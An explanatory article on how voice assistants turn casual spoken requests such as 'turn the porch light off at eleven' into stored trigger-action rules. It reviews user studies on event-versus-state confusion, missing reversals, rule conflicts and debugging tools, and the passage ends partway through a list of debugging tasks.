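# Turning casual spoken requests into persistent automation rules safely

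## From a spoken request to a stored rule

A trigger-action rule is a stored instruction that performs an action whenever a stated trigger occurs. Such rules control lights, heating, locks and reminders, and people now create them by talking. When someone tells a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa to "turn the porch light off at eleven", the software may turn the request into a rule that runs for months without anyone checking it.

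The request leaves several questions open. The speaker may mean tonight or every night. Someone in the household may still be out at eleven and need the light to get in. The light may or may not need to come back on the next evening, and the speaker may want the rule to end at some point, such as when a visitor in the front bedroom goes home. If each of these is a choice between two answers, twelve different rules fit the request. Four run tonight only and eight run every night, since only a repeating rule might need an end date. Each rule that fits what the user said is called a candidate rule. Not every gap matters; for example, nobody needs to ask whether "eleven" means the morning.

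Google has handled requests that don't specify whether they should repeat in two opposite ways. *Scheduling smart home Actions*, its guidance for developers, describes "Hey Google, turn on the lights at 7 AM" as an ordinary command that the assistant carries out later, on the same day or another day within the next week. In the Google Home app's tool for writing automations from a description, the user has to ask for a single occasion. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* tells people to include words like "only once" or "the next time". The porch-light request could therefore plausibly lapse after one night in one part of Google's software and persist in another.

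In *Programming IoT-spaces*, Soares, Dias and colleagues (2021) gave 20 people the plan of a model house and a list of its devices, and asked them to write down any automations they liked. Of the 177 answers, 42 ran devices on a schedule and only 2 were one-time actions. This seems to suggest that "every night" is the more common reading, but the survey asked for home automation, so the respondents already had recurring behaviour in mind, and someone making a casual spoken request may not. The researchers also had to guess a little when they sorted the answers. They counted a request beginning "When time is 7:30 am, turn on the coffee machine" as a schedule, although it could equally refer to a single morning.

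### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has four parts, and the porch-light request supplies two of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the porch-light request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | What sets the rule off | The clock reaches eleven |
| Condition | What must also be true at that moment | Unsaid (perhaps "everyone is home") |
| Action | What the software then does | Switch the porch light off |
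| Lifetime | How long the rule stays in force | Unsaid (one night, a fortnight, for good) |

Google's version has three parts, which it calls starters, conditions and actions. Any one of several starters can set an automation off. The software then checks the conditions, and the user chooses whether all of them must hold or just one. No part specifies how long the automation should last, though Google deletes a one-time automation as soon as it starts. The chat assistant for household reminders in *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (Chan, Gharat and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to specifying this. It must find out what the user wants to remember and when, and it can also record a date and whether the reminder recurs. These fields distinguish one-time reminders from recurring ones, but the date on which a recurring rule should stop is a further choice.

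The list of parts matters because software tends to prompt users for missing fields in its own form. Google requires a valid automation to have at least one starter and one action. The porch-light request has both, so it meets that standard even though none of its gaps have been filled.

### Events and states

An event, such as a door opening, happens at an instant, while a state, such as a door being open, lasts for a period. In 2015 Huang and Cakmak argued in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* that the tools of the time blurred the two, partly because of the phrase "if this, then that". It resembles the if-statement in ordinary programming languages, which tests whether something is true when the program reaches that line. Rule software usually runs the action when it receives a signal instead.

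The distinction between events and states determines which combinations make sense. An event works well with a state, which serves as the rule's condition. For example, "if the doorbell rings and it is between three and five" fires when the bell rings between those hours. A rule that requires two events, such as the doorbell ringing and the sun setting, almost never fires, because both would have to happen at the same instant. A rule with only a state leaves it unclear when the action should start. Huang and Cakmak take an example from earlier research, "If I am sleeping, turn the stereo off", which could mean the moment of falling asleep or any time during the night. Their experiments found that people do interpret such rules differently. IFTTT, the web service that made these rules popular, avoided the problem by offering changes of state as triggers, so users pick "the temperature drops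 below" rather than "the temperature is below".

For the porch light, "at eleven" is an event and "after eleven" is a state. If somebody comes home at half past eleven and switches the light on by hand, a rule that fires at eleven has already run, so the light stays on. A rule that keeps the light off after eleven switches it off again, possibly while the person still needs it.

Software can work out an event from a state if it remembers the previous reading. In the system that Chan and colleagues built, a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) writes a short function for each reminder, and the system runs that function at fixed intervals. One of their functions reminds the user about the stove on the way out. It has to catch the front door opening, and it does so by comparing two readings:

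door opens at check *t* = (door is open at *t*) and (door was not open at *t* − 1)

The function then checks whether the stove is on, and requests the reminder only if both conditions are true. Without the comparison, it would request the reminder at every check while the door was open and the stove was on. A user would notice that mistake fairly quickly, but the same mistake in a rule that acts silently could go unnoticed for a long time.

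### How actions end

Huang and Cakmak also sort actions by what happens after they start:

- An instantaneous action, such as sending an email, is over at once and leaves the system ready to do it again.
- An extended action, such as brewing a pot of coffee, takes a few minutes, during which the machine can't start another pot, and then finishes without help.
- A sustained action has an effect that lasts until something reverses it. Switching on the lights and setting a thermostat are both of this kind.

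Sustained actions cause most of the problems. Reversing one takes a second rule, but the wording of the first can suggest that the action will end by itself. Someone who sets the lights to come on "if it is between three and four" may well expect them to go off at four. Storing a rule that starts a sustained action without one that ends it is an error called a missing reversal. Huang and Cakmak suggested that the software should warn the user at that point and offer to create the second rule. Sometimes the request says when the action should end, as when one of the people surveyed by Soares and colleagues asked for the garden watering to run at 23:00 "for 10 minutes".

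Switching a light *off* is also a sustained action. Suppose a porch light has been on day and night, and a new rule turns it off at eleven every night. After the first evening, the light stays off until something turns it back on. The rule works as intended if someone switches the light on by hand at dusk, or if the household already has a routine like one of Google's own examples, which turns on a porch light every day at sunset. So whether the request needs a companion rule to turn the light back on depends partly on what else the assistant has stored. The assistant can look that up even if the speaker set up the sunset routine two years ago and has forgotten it.

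### Why a stored rule differs from a command

People were writing small programs for video recorders and boilers long before voice assistants. Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* (2002) proposed that researchers take this seriously as programming, because the user is "specifying behaviour to occur at some future time". Speaking to a computer could also count. Someone who flips a switch sees the result and can flip it back, but someone who writes a rule can't inspect the situations in which it will run, because they lie in the future and there are many of them. Blackwell calls these "abstraction over time" and "abstraction over a class of situations".

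If the assistant misunderstands a command to turn off the porch light, the wrong lamp goes out once and the speaker can correct it immediately, but a wrong rule repeats the error. A nightly rule that runs from the first of October to the end of March would repeat it 182 times. The person who could correct it may be asleep or away when the rule runs, or may be the one on the dark porch. A correct rule can also become wrong when the household changes. If a daughter takes a job with late shifts, a rule that suited everyone in October may now turn the light off an hour before she gets home. Errors with other devices can be more serious, and Huang and Cakmak mention doors that unlock at the wrong time and thermostats that nobody turns back down.

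Blackwell's paper also helps explain why speech might make things worse. He treats deciding to write a program as an investment of attention. The user concentrates now to avoid concentrating later, and risks that the program won't save that effort or will create extra work. Somebody who stays up late to press "record" because they don't trust the timer has judged that risk too high. Speech makes entering a rule almost effortless, but it helps much less with what Blackwell calls specification, which is identifying when the program will run and allowing for variation in the circumstances. A language model can produce the code, but a seven-word request doesn't include the fact that the daughter works late on Thursdays.

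### Four responses

An assistant that receives the porch-light request has four responses open to it:

- It can act at once or store the most likely rule, without troubling the speaker further.
- It can ask a clarifying question, meaning a question whose answer changes which rule it stores, such as "Tonight, or every night?"
- It can give a read-back, a restatement of the rule it is about to store, for the user to confirm or correct: "Every night at eleven, even if someone is out, until you cancel it."
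- It can refuse, because the porch light has no connection to the system or because the action is too risky to leave to a rule.

*LocalIntent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for smart buildings that similarly separates immediate commands from stored rules, and adds clarification and rejection. The system should reject a request when the building lacks the means to carry it out, and ask for clarification when the building has the means but necessary information is missing. "Turn on the meeting-room lights" is a command, and adding "whenever occupancy is detected" makes it a rule. The porch-light request is harder because it contains no "whenever". The scheme has no read-back, and it rejects requests based on what the building can do, not on whether a rule would be wise.

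### From web forms to language models

IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", was the first popular service for these rules. It began as a private test in December 2010, opened to the public in 2011, and by its own account has served more than 32 million people (IFTTT, 2025). At first it had little to do with houses. Popular Science's *IFTTT Launches, Letting Normal People Program “If This, Then That” Tools* (2011) gives examples such as copying saved articles from one reading service to another, and getting a text message when a favourite comedian tweets about coming to town. A mistake in a rule like that does little harm. In 2012 the service added Belkin's WeMo devices, its first smart-home connection, and rules could then act on physical things. As late as 2015, each rule allowed only one trigger event and no further condition, so a user could not write "turn the porch light off at eleven,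 but only if everyone is home".

Voice assistants followed in September 2017, when Amazon's *Introducing the Next Generation of Echo* (2017) described how saying "Alexa, good morning" could turn on the lights, start the coffee and read out the forecast. The same feature could run actions daily, weekly or at weekends. According to VentureBeat's *Amazon debuts Alexa Routines for customizable and scheduled tasks*, this was the first time Alexa could do anything on a schedule. Google prepared its own routines in March 2018, and Android Police (2018) listed six ready-made ones, including Bedtime and Leaving home.

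For years people built most of these routines by hand, on a screen. Consumer Reports describes the old Alexa method as "If, Then" statements with "lots of checkboxes", and calls it tedious. Now a language model builds the routine from a description. Users of Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, describe the routine aloud, Google Home accepts a typed or spoken description, and IFTTT offers to build one from "a simple prompt".

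A form with a checkbox for each day of the week has one advantage over a spoken request, because it makes the user decide whether the rule applies on Saturdays. The Consumer Reports reviewer asked Alexa+ to turn on the backyard lights if a camera detected motion "in the middle of the night". That phrasing is natural, but it leaves the software to choose the hours.

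## When a rule should start and stop: experiments from 2015

People disagree about rules that look exact, as well as about vague phrases such as "in the middle of the night". In 2015 Huang and Cakmak measured this disagreement in two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 60 people read rules for an imaginary smart home and chose from a list when each action would start and end. In the second, 42 people built rules on a web page to produce behaviour that the researchers had described. Slightly more than half of each group had never programmed, and only one person in either group had used IFTTT.

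### The logic of combined triggers

Huang and Cakmak first defined a logical meaning for each kind of rule, which they expected most people to share. A rule with a single event runs when the event happens. A rule with a single state runs as soon as the state becomes true, because any delay would leave a period when the rule should apply but doesn't.

As explained earlier, an event combined with a state runs the action at the event if the state is true, and a rule with two events almost never runs. Two states together make a third state, which is true whenever both of them are, so the rule runs when this joint state begins:

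action starts at the later of (start of A, start of B), if A and B are both true then

Under the rule "if it is raining and it is between 3:00 and 4:00", the action starts at 3:00 if it rains from 2:40 to 3:20, and at 3:30 if the rain begins then.

"At eleven, if everyone is home, turn the porch light off" combines an event with a state, so the software checks who is home only once, at eleven. If the daughter gets home at 11:30, the light stays on until somebody switches it off. "If it is after eleven and everyone is home, turn the porch light off" combines two states, so it turns the light off when she arrives. Most people would probably use the two sentences interchangeably.

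*An Approach to Explainable Automations in Daily Environments* (Maenza, Mattioli and Paternò, 2024) points out that the scheme leaves it unclear whether an instantaneous action triggered by a state should happen once or repeat for as long as the state lasts. For example, "If it is raining, send me an email" could produce one email or repeated emails until the rain stops.

### When people expected the action to start

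The table compares the logical start of six rules from the first experiment with the answers that the 60 people gave.

| Trigger | Logical start | People who chose it | Other common answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It turns 10:00 am | At 10:00 | 53 | Within a minute (6) |
| The doorbell rings | At the ring | 38 | Within a minute (16) |
| It is raining | When the rain starts | 18 | Within a minute (19), within ten minutes (17) |
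| It is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm | At 3:00 | 4 | Any time in that hour (46) |
| It turns 10:00 am and the doorbell rings | Only if both happen at once, so almost never | 37 | Within a minute of each other (12), within five minutes (7) |
| It is raining and it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm | When the later of the two begins | 18 | Any time while both are true (23), only if the rain starts during the hour (12) |

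For the two rules with a single event, 91 of the 120 answers (75.8%) had the action start at once, compared with 22 of 120 (18.3%) for the two rules with a single state. Huang and Cakmak print 36.7% for the state rules, but that is 22 divided by the 60 people rather than the 120 answers, so it understates the gap.

The average for states also combines very different results for rain and clock time. Nine in ten people expected the rain rule to start within ten minutes of the rain. They seem to have thought of rain as having a beginning but no exact starting moment; one respondent wrote that the weather can "fade-in/fade-out". For the hour between three and four, 46 of the 60 thought the action could happen at any time. This is the clearest case of a majority departing from the logical reading. Someone who asks for the garden to be watered "between six and seven" may be setting limits and leaving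 the exact time open. Software that starts at six satisfies that request, but software that picks any time within the hour could fail a person who wanted the lights on throughout.

With two states, no majority of respondents agreed on one interpretation. Two respondents picked at random would have given the same answer only 27% of the time, compared with 79% for "if it turns 10:00 am". If the respondents are similar to people in a typical household, two people who live together may agree on the wording of such a rule and still expect it to do different things.

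The answers about two events are harder to interpret. Of the 37 people counted as logical, only 4 said the action would not occur. The other 33 said it would occur if the bell rang at exactly 10:00, which is correct, but they may not have realised how rarely that happens. Later in the questionnaire, the researchers explained the problem and asked whether software should allow such rules. Many respondents still said yes. One wanted to add a duration, such as "within 5 minutes", and some thought the system should work out a sensible meaning itself.

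Rules that combined an event with a state caused the least trouble. Across three such rules, an average of 85% of answers had the action start when the event occurred, as long as the state was true. However, these questions offered only two possible moments: the event happening while the state was already true, or the two beginning together. The second experiment tested the same combination with a concrete case, and people did much worse. The rule began "If I arrive at home", required the time to be between six and eleven in the evening, and turned the lights on. People were asked what would happen if they got home at five. Only 24 of 42 correctly said that the lights would stay off. Eight expected them to come on at six, and 10 at any time between six and eleven. These 18 people seem to have read "arrive at home" as "am at home".

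### Whether the lights go off again

The first experiment also asked when actions would end. Nobody had much difficulty with emails or coffee, which finish by themselves. For turning on the lights, a sustained action, the logical answer is "never", since none of the rules included a way of turning them off. With an event as the trigger, 36 people gave that answer for "it turns 10:00 am" and 31 for the doorbell, or 56% of answers on average. With a state, only 18 gave it for rain and 22 for the hour between three and four, an average of 33%. (The sentence in the paper about states has this the wrong way round, as if 33% expected the lights to go off. The chart counts the people who said they would stay on.)

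In two thirds of the answers about state rules, people expected the lights to go off or gave some other ending, even though nothing in the rule would switch them off. They may have assumed that the action ends when the state does. That can't be the whole explanation, because 44% of the answers about event rules were also something other than "never", and a doorbell ring has no later ending that people could have matched the action to.

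The people in the second experiment did better with a similar event rule. Asked about "If the time is 6:00 pm, then turn the lights on", 39 of 42 said that the lights would not turn off. They had just built some rules, which may have helped. The question also opened with the words "If this is the only rule", and I suspect this reminder helped too.

The same people were less sure about a rule triggered by a state. For "If it is snowing, then turn the thermostat to 75 degrees F", 15 of the 42 expected the thermostat to turn off when the snow stopped.

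### What people wrote themselves

The web page in the second experiment resembled IFTTT, except that it allowed several triggers in one rule. After choosing the first trigger from a menu, people clicked "and this" to add another or "then that" to move on to the action.

One task described a job that starts at 9:00 and asked for a rule that sends an email on days when the person gets to work on time. Half the participants, 21 of 42, wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". This rule almost never fires because it needs two events to happen at the same time. If the software checks once a minute, the person has to walk in during that one minute, and somebody who arrives at 8:50 gets no email. Nine people wrote the version that works, "If it turns 9:00 am and I am currently at work", and three found another correct rule, such as arriving between 8:00 and 9:00. The menu listed "arrive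 at" right beside "am currently at", so most people had probably seen both. Huang and Cakmak suggest that people think of arriving as a state that lasts for the rest of the day, which would also explain the wrong answers about getting home at five.

A two-event rule can have more serious consequences when it controls a door. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were expecting visitors at three, and showed them a rule that unlocks the front door for ten seconds if the doorbell rings and the time is 3:00 pm. Twenty-nine of the 42 said they would use it. Some of them thought it would work only at exactly 3:00 and others thought it would work for a minute, but under either interpretation the door would stay locked for a guest who rang at 3:05.

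The thermostat task produced the strongest evidence of missing reversals. It asked for the thermostat to be off "as much as possible", unless the temperature outside was below 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4°C), when it should be set to 72. Although the description stated both halves of the behaviour, 33 of the 42 participants wrote only the rule that turns the heating on. Only 6 also wrote one that turns it off when the weather warms up, and the other 3 made different mistakes. With only the first rule, one cold morning in October sets the heating to 72, and it stays there after the weather warms up until someone notices and changes it.

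Huang and Cakmak think people left out the second rule because they believed the heating would stop by itself, but this seems to explain less than half of the cases. Only 15 people said that the thermostat in the snow question would turn off without help, so at least 18 of the 33 who left out the second rule correctly said, a few minutes later, that a very similar rule would not undo itself. Some may have changed their minds in between, but many probably just forgot. An assistant can correct the false belief by warning that the heating won't turn off by itself, but an offer to add the second rule would be more useful to someone who already knows that and forgot.

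When the task was to send an email if someone was detected in the house during working hours, 8 people also forgot to include the hours, so their rule would report the family's own movements every evening. Those unwanted emails would annoy the owner into fixing the rule, but an email that should arrive during working hours and doesn't is much easier to miss.

### Why accurate transcription isn't enough

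Suppose someone says "when I get to work and it's nine, send me an email", and the assistant stores exactly that. The rule is wrong, but comparing it with the speaker's words would not reveal the error. The thermostat rule has the same problem, since each of its words matches part of what the person wanted.

Software can catch both errors without knowing anything about the speaker, by counting the events in a rule and checking whether a sustained action has anything to end it. Huang and Cakmak suggest that a system could refuse to create a rule with two events, or offer to replace one of them with a state, such as "the doorbell rang in the past 2 minutes". The replacement makes a rule that would never run usable, but somebody has to choose the length of time. Respondents in the first experiment were divided between an exact match, one minute and five minutes, so an assistant that chooses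 without telling the user is guessing.

Disagreement about when a state rule starts is harder to catch, because "between three and four" is valid under either reading. The assistant would need to determine which one the speaker means. For some actions the choice makes no practical difference, and an assistant that asked every time would become tiresome. It matters for the lights, where one reading gives a full hour of light and the other might give ten minutes.

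### How far the results reach

The participants were anonymous online workers in the United States who worked with hypothetical homes and other people's ideas, and they never lived with the rules. They also read and clicked on written text, and Huang and Cakmak acknowledge that the results could depend on the study's exact wording and on its interface, which was modelled on IFTTT. Spoken requests could produce better or worse results. People who describe their own plans aloud know what they want, which should help, but they don't see a menu that lists "arrive at" next to "am currently at".

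Later studies have tested the same confusions with different methods. In *Understanding User Needs in Smart Homes and How to Fulfil Them* (2023), Mattioli and Paternò addressed the problem of borrowed ideas by giving 34 students a week to write down automations they would like in their own homes. The students had taken courses in web programming and been taught the difference between events and conditions, but they still sometimes used "if" and "when" interchangeably for the two. Of their 204 automations, 50 didn't fit the standard form of a rule, and 19 of those needed an extra statement about time in the trigger.

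Some of these requests leave the timing implicit in an ordinary verb. "If the refrigerator remains open, send a message to your cell phone" doesn't specify how long the door must stay open before the message is sent. Another student wanted the stove to turn off when they left the kitchen only if they had forgotten it, but no sensor detects forgetting. The students used "while" six times, each time for a sustained action tied to a condition, as in "while the user is cooking activate the hob extractor fan". If an assistant stores that only as a rule that starts the fan when cooking begins, the rule will be missing its reversal, even though the speaker indicated when the fan should stop.

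Teaching people about events and states doesn't remove the errors either. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, gave 30 students with no programming experience a tutorial on the difference, and printed events and states in different colours. The students then chose from four answers to predict what each set of rules would do. They were right 64% of the time when the rules began with "if", and 79% when separate words introduced events and states. Two of the six scenarios contained deliberate bugs, so these figures don't measure the event-state confusion alone.

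Preventing bad combinations also has a limited effect. Rough and Quigley (2017), in *TAPping into Mental Models with Blocks*, tested a tool in which users build rules from jigsaw-like pieces, and the pieces for two events don't fit together. Their 10 participants, who had little or no programming experience, couldn't build a two-event rule, but some put a trigger or a condition where they needed an action. For example, when asked to turn on a phone's Bluetooth sensor when the user got home, some chose the sensor's trigger because it had the right name. Palekar (2019) included two-event rules and missing reversals in a longer list of user errors.

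A language built around contexts, meaning situations that last for a time, may help more. In *CCBL*, Terrier, Demeure and Caffiau (2017) asked 21 adults, about half of them programmers, to express four increasingly complex behaviours both in such a language and as ordinary rules with events, conditions and actions. The participants made significantly fewer errors with contexts. The experiment was small, but it suggests that some mistakes come from making people translate a lasting situation into separate moments. An assistant that builds the rules itself could do that translation, provided it keeps track of when the situation is supposed to end.

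## Bugs in stored rules: studies from 2019 to 2022

Most of the mistakes in the 2015 experiments involved only one rule. As a household adds more rules, it also gets mistakes caused by how the rules combine, and some that depend on the software's processing order. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) sorted these mistakes into ten classes, then tested whether people could predict what a rule containing one would do.

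### Ten classes of bug

Some bugs can only occur if the rule language treats time in a particular way, so the researchers first set out the possible ways. Baicu (2023), in *Can Smart Home Action Multiplexing Solve Priority Conflicts?*, reproduces their list of bugs, which refers to three kinds of language:

- An event–event language joins two events and gives them a time window, as in "if the clock strikes six and the sun rises within ten minutes".
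- An event–state language starts the action at an event, provided that some state holds, as in "when I get home, while it is dark".
- A state–state language uses only states, so two rules can apply to the same lamp for hours. Priorities settle which rule wins.

| Bug | What goes wrong | How it could look at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite loop | One rule sets off another, which sets off the first | A sensor turns the porch light on in the dark and off in the light, and the lamp shines on the sensor |
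| Contradictory action | The same kind of loop, spread over a longer time | The heating and the air conditioning take turns all afternoon |
| Repeated triggering | An event keeps happening, or a state stays true, so the rule keeps running | A cat on the drive produces forty emails |
| Nondeterministic timing | Two events arrive almost together, and the result depends on which one the software handles first | Sunrise sets off one rule that opens the window and another that closes it |
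| Extended action | The rule ignores how long its action takes | A rule calls a taxi for as long as none has arrived, and orders several |
| Missing reversal | People assume that something will undo the action | The lights come on at dusk and stay on all night |
| Secure-default bias | People assume that the safer thing happens | A rule unlocks the door for a guest, and everyone expects it to lock again |
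| Time-window fallacy | People replace the stated window with a more natural one | "Within five minutes of three o'clock" becomes "mid-afternoon" |
| Priority conflict | People ignore the stated priorities and expect whatever the owner probably wanted | The "night" rule outranks the "full moon" rule, but people expect the full-moon brightness |
| Flipped triggers | People think the two halves of a trigger can swap places | Someone already at home expects "when I get home, while it is dark" to turn the lights on at dusk |

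In the five classes from missing reversal onwards, the software follows the rule exactly, but people wrongly expect it to do something else. "Flipped triggers" is the name for the 2015 mistake of reading "arrive at home" as "am at home".

Six of the ten bugs can occur in any of the three languages. Extended actions and priority conflicts can occur only in the state–state language, the time-window fallacy only in the event–event language, and flipped triggers in both languages that use events. By this count, the event–state language is slightly safer than the other two, with seven possible bugs instead of eight, but the count doesn't consider how often each bug occurs.

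Brackenbury and colleagues assigned each of 153 people to one of the languages and showed them a series of prewritten rules, half of which contained a bug. For most of the ten bug classes, people predicted a rule's behaviour less accurately when the bug was present. They didn't write any rules themselves, so these errors come purely from reading. Someone who hears a read-back is in much the same position, and the read-back only helps if they can tell that the rule will misbehave.

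Changing the form of the rule helps with some of these bugs. In *SENSATION*, Desolda, Greco and colleagues (2021) built a tool that makes the user fill in an action ("do"), exactly one event ("when") and any states ("while"). They compared it with an existing tool that didn't separate events from states, using four tasks, three of which were designed to provoke bugs from the 2019 list. Each of the 38 students whose results they analysed used both tools, and scored two points for a correct rule and one for a partly correct rule.

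On a task about closing the windows if it starts to rain while nobody is home, the average score rose from 0.34 to 0.7 out of 2, which is still poor, especially for students who rated their own knowledge of technology as good. The task meant to provoke flipped triggers was "With the alarm on, there must be no open windows". To satisfy it, the software has to react when the alarm goes on and also when a window opens later. The average score was about 1.2 with both tools, but with the new tool 23 people got it right and 15 failed, while with the old one 9 got it right, 27 got half of it and 2 failed. Desolda and colleagues add that many participants found this task ambiguous, so its scores may be weak evidence about either tool.

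### Eight platforms in January 2019

In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner collected nine classes of error from earlier research and checked whether a user could make each one on Amazon Alexa, Google Home, IFTTT, Microsoft Flow, Zapier, automate.io, SmartRules and Stringify. Two of the researchers independently judged each platform as it stood on 21 January 2019, using the same example rules. The table gives their results and what they thought software could do about each error.

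| Error | Example | Platforms that allowed it | What software can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two events | "If I arrive at work and it turns nine" | 0 of 8 | Detect and prevent it |
| Two states | "If the door is open and the light is on" | 0 of 8 | Detect and prevent it |
| Missing reversal | Lights on at six, with nothing to turn them off at midnight | 8 of 8 | Detect it, but only the user can judge |
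| Conflict between rules | One rule locks the doors at night, another unlocks them when someone comes home | 8 of 8 | Detect it, but only the user can judge |
| Chain of rules | One rule sends an email, and its arrival starts another rule | 6 of 8 | Detect it, but only the user can judge |
| Secrecy violation | Private information reaches the public | 8 of 8 | Detect it, but only the user can judge |
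| Integrity violation | A stranger's post controls a lamp | 7 of 8 | Detect it, but only the user can judge |
| Missing trigger or condition | The porch light goes off at eleven while someone is out | 3 of 8 | Neither detect nor prevent it |
| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors and leaves out the basement | 6 of 8 | Neither detect nor prevent it |

Nine errors on eight platforms make 72 cases. Users could make the error in 46 of them, and the platform lacked a feature the error requires in 22. The platform blocked the error in only 4 cases, all on Stringify and SmartRules, which stopped people from combining two events or two states. Stringify displayed an error message when the user tried to save such a rule. SmartRules offered only two sentence patterns, "if any of these events" and "while all of these states", so users couldn't create the confusing combinations.

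The count understates the trouble users would have at home in the 22 cases where a feature was missing. For example, IFTTT still had no way to add a condition, so Palekar and colleagues recorded that its users couldn't make the missing-condition error. But those users' porch lights would still go off at eleven when someone was out. At least one score is also odd, because the researchers marked missing actions as impossible on Alexa even though it could run several actions in one routine.

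### What software can tell from the rule alone

The table's last column is probably the most useful part of the paper for anyone designing an assistant, because it separates errors that software can handle alone from those that need a person.

Two-event rules are the easy case for blocking, since the software only has to count the events and hardly anyone wants a rule that almost never runs. Palekar and colleagues also block two-state rules because the action might run once or continuously. This seems less convincing. Huang and Cakmak had given such rules a definite meaning, and a family with a late worker might well want the rule "if it is after eleven and everyone is home, turn the porch light off." Asking the user when the action should run would resolve the ambiguity without blocking a useful rule.

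If a rule turns the porch light off and no rule turns it back on, the software can detect the missing reversal, but it can't tell whether somebody turns the light on by hand. It also can't tell whether a rule that posts photographs publicly is a leak or what the owner wants. Blocking all such rules would block some good ones, so the most the software can do on its own is detect them and ask the owner.

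Analyzing a rule alone cannot reveal a missing condition, because whether the condition is needed depends on how the household lives. Palekar and colleagues give the example of a user who programs "If it is 11pm, turn off the porch light" and later comes home from a late night out to a dark house, having forgotten to add "and I am home". The rule has a valid trigger and a valid action, and it would be correct in a household where everyone is in bed by ten.

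The information therefore has to come from somewhere else, and Palekar and colleagues suggest a few sources, including a large collection of other people's rules. If many households add "and everyone is home" to rules like this, the software could suggest it to someone who hasn't. They propose the same method for finding missing reversals, since a rule that turns lights on usually has a matching rule that turns them off. But if most people forget the same thing, as 33 of 42 did with the thermostat in 2015, the software will learn from their rules that leaving it out is normal.

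Palekar and colleagues also suggest checking a rule by describing a situation to the user and asking what should happen. Their example for a rule that locks the doors after eight is "If it is 9pm, should the door be locked or unlocked?" For the porch light, a better question would be whether it should go off at eleven if someone is still out. That could remind the user of the forgotten daughter, but the software would first have to pick out that situation from a great many others. They acknowledge this problem and also warn that people stop paying attention to prompts if they get too many.

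### Inferring a missing trigger

In 2016, Nandi and Ernst presented a tool that finds missing triggers in *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, so it may seem odd to call these errors undetectable. Palekar and colleagues cite the tool, but their porch-light example is close to the opposite error. Nandi and Ernst studied openHAB, open-source software in which a rule can have several triggers and any one of them starts it. Leaving out a trigger there makes the rule run too rarely, whereas leaving out the condition on the porch light makes its rule run too often.

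In openHAB, the action part of a rule is a short script that can check the state of devices before it does anything. The tool, TrigGen, works backwards from that script without running it, a method known as static analysis:

1. It lists every device or stored value that the script mentions, and replaces any group, such as "all the lights", with its members.
2. It drops each one whose value the script never reads before overwriting it. A change in such a value can't affect the result, so it would be pointless as a trigger.
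3. It compares the remaining list with the triggers that the user wrote, and reports any that are missing.

One user wrote a rule that seems meant to stop the house from being marked "away" and "sleeping" at the same time. The rule runs only when "away" changes. It then checks both values and turns "sleeping" off if "away" is on. If something turns "sleeping" on while "away" is already on, the rule doesn't run and both values stay on. TrigGen would add a change in "sleeping" as a second trigger.

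Nandi and Ernst ran the tool on 96 rules that openHAB users had shared online. It produced a full list of triggers for 91 of them. According to the tool, 77 of the 96 rules (80%) had too few triggers. Most of the people who wrote these rules were presumably fairly technical, since openHAB scripts resemble the programming language Java.

The 80% figure assumes, though, that a rule should run again whenever anything it checks changes. That suits a rule meant to keep something always true, but other rules should check only at a certain moment. Suppose the porch-light rule starts at eleven, and its script turns the light off if everyone is home. TrigGen would report that a change in "everyone is home" is missing from the triggers. With that trigger added, the light would go off when the daughter gets in at half past eleven, which is useful. But it would also go off if the last person got home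 at six in the evening, because the script doesn't check the time.

The tool also assumes the script is correct. If the user forgot about the daughter, the script doesn't mention who is home, so TrigGen has nothing to infer from. It produced no output for five of the 96 rules, whose scripts didn't refer to the device that should start them. It generates only triggers based on a change in a device or stored value, so it can't supply a missing time-of-day trigger.

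### Rules that clash or set each other off

The "away" and "sleeping" bug becomes more serious when combined with another rule. Nandi and Ernst describe a house that messages its owner when a visitor approaches, except when everyone is asleep. If the house can be "away" and "sleeping" at once, the visitor rule turns the messages off while the house is empty, which is when the owner most needs them. Each rule looks reasonable, and checking the visitor rule would not reveal the bug.

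Software can detect that one rule will set off another when the first changes a value that triggers the second. This is much harder when the link between them is physical. Palekar and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that has no digital link to a rule about room temperature but eventually triggers it by warming the room. They suggest listing which actions can cause which triggers, but the software would probably have to model heat and light to complete that list. It also needs access to every rule. A household may control one lamp through both the manufacturer's app and a voice assistant, in which case no single platform has all the rules.

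Conflicts are simpler to spot, since the software can look for two rules that control the same device. For example, one rule might turn the porch light on when somebody approaches, and another might keep it off after eleven. The two rules conflict when somebody arrives at half past eleven. However, many rules share a device without conflicting, such as one that turns a lamp on at sunset and one that turns it off at eleven. TrigGen also warned about possible conflicts, and 7 of its 18 warnings were false alarms.

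Once the software has found a real conflict, somebody has to decide what should happen. Baicu describes a tool from *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) that warns users about inconsistent rules and simulates them step by step. The user then has to delete or reword one of the rules. A later system, FortClash, predicts clashes and lets people suppress an action once, because they sometimes struggle to write a better general rule. This suits the porch light quite well, since a parent who knows that the daughter is out tonight can leave the light on without working out a condition that covers every night.

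Baicu also tested how well people understand a conflict while it is happening. The 24 participants, all in their twenties, watched a lamp change colour or brightness and used two rules to work out what had happened in the room. In some versions the lamp followed the latest event, and in others it mixed or alternated the two results, or signalled an error. Participants tended to prefer whatever seemed familiar and took little effort, without considering whether they had understood it correctly. Following the latest rule may therefore be popular partly because it hides the conflict.

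### Repairing a rule after it goes wrong

Software can't catch every bug in advance, so it matters whether people can repair a rule that has gone wrong. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied the whole repair process by putting 30 people from the United States in a simulated 3D house with 162 devices, where participants could walk around and speed up time. The participants spent 84 hours on the study in total, or nearly three hours each.

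Each person received five sets of rules that almost worked:

- A light came on even when the room was already bright.
- A blind opened when it was dark outside.
- A light came on too late in winter.
- A garage door sometimes stayed open.
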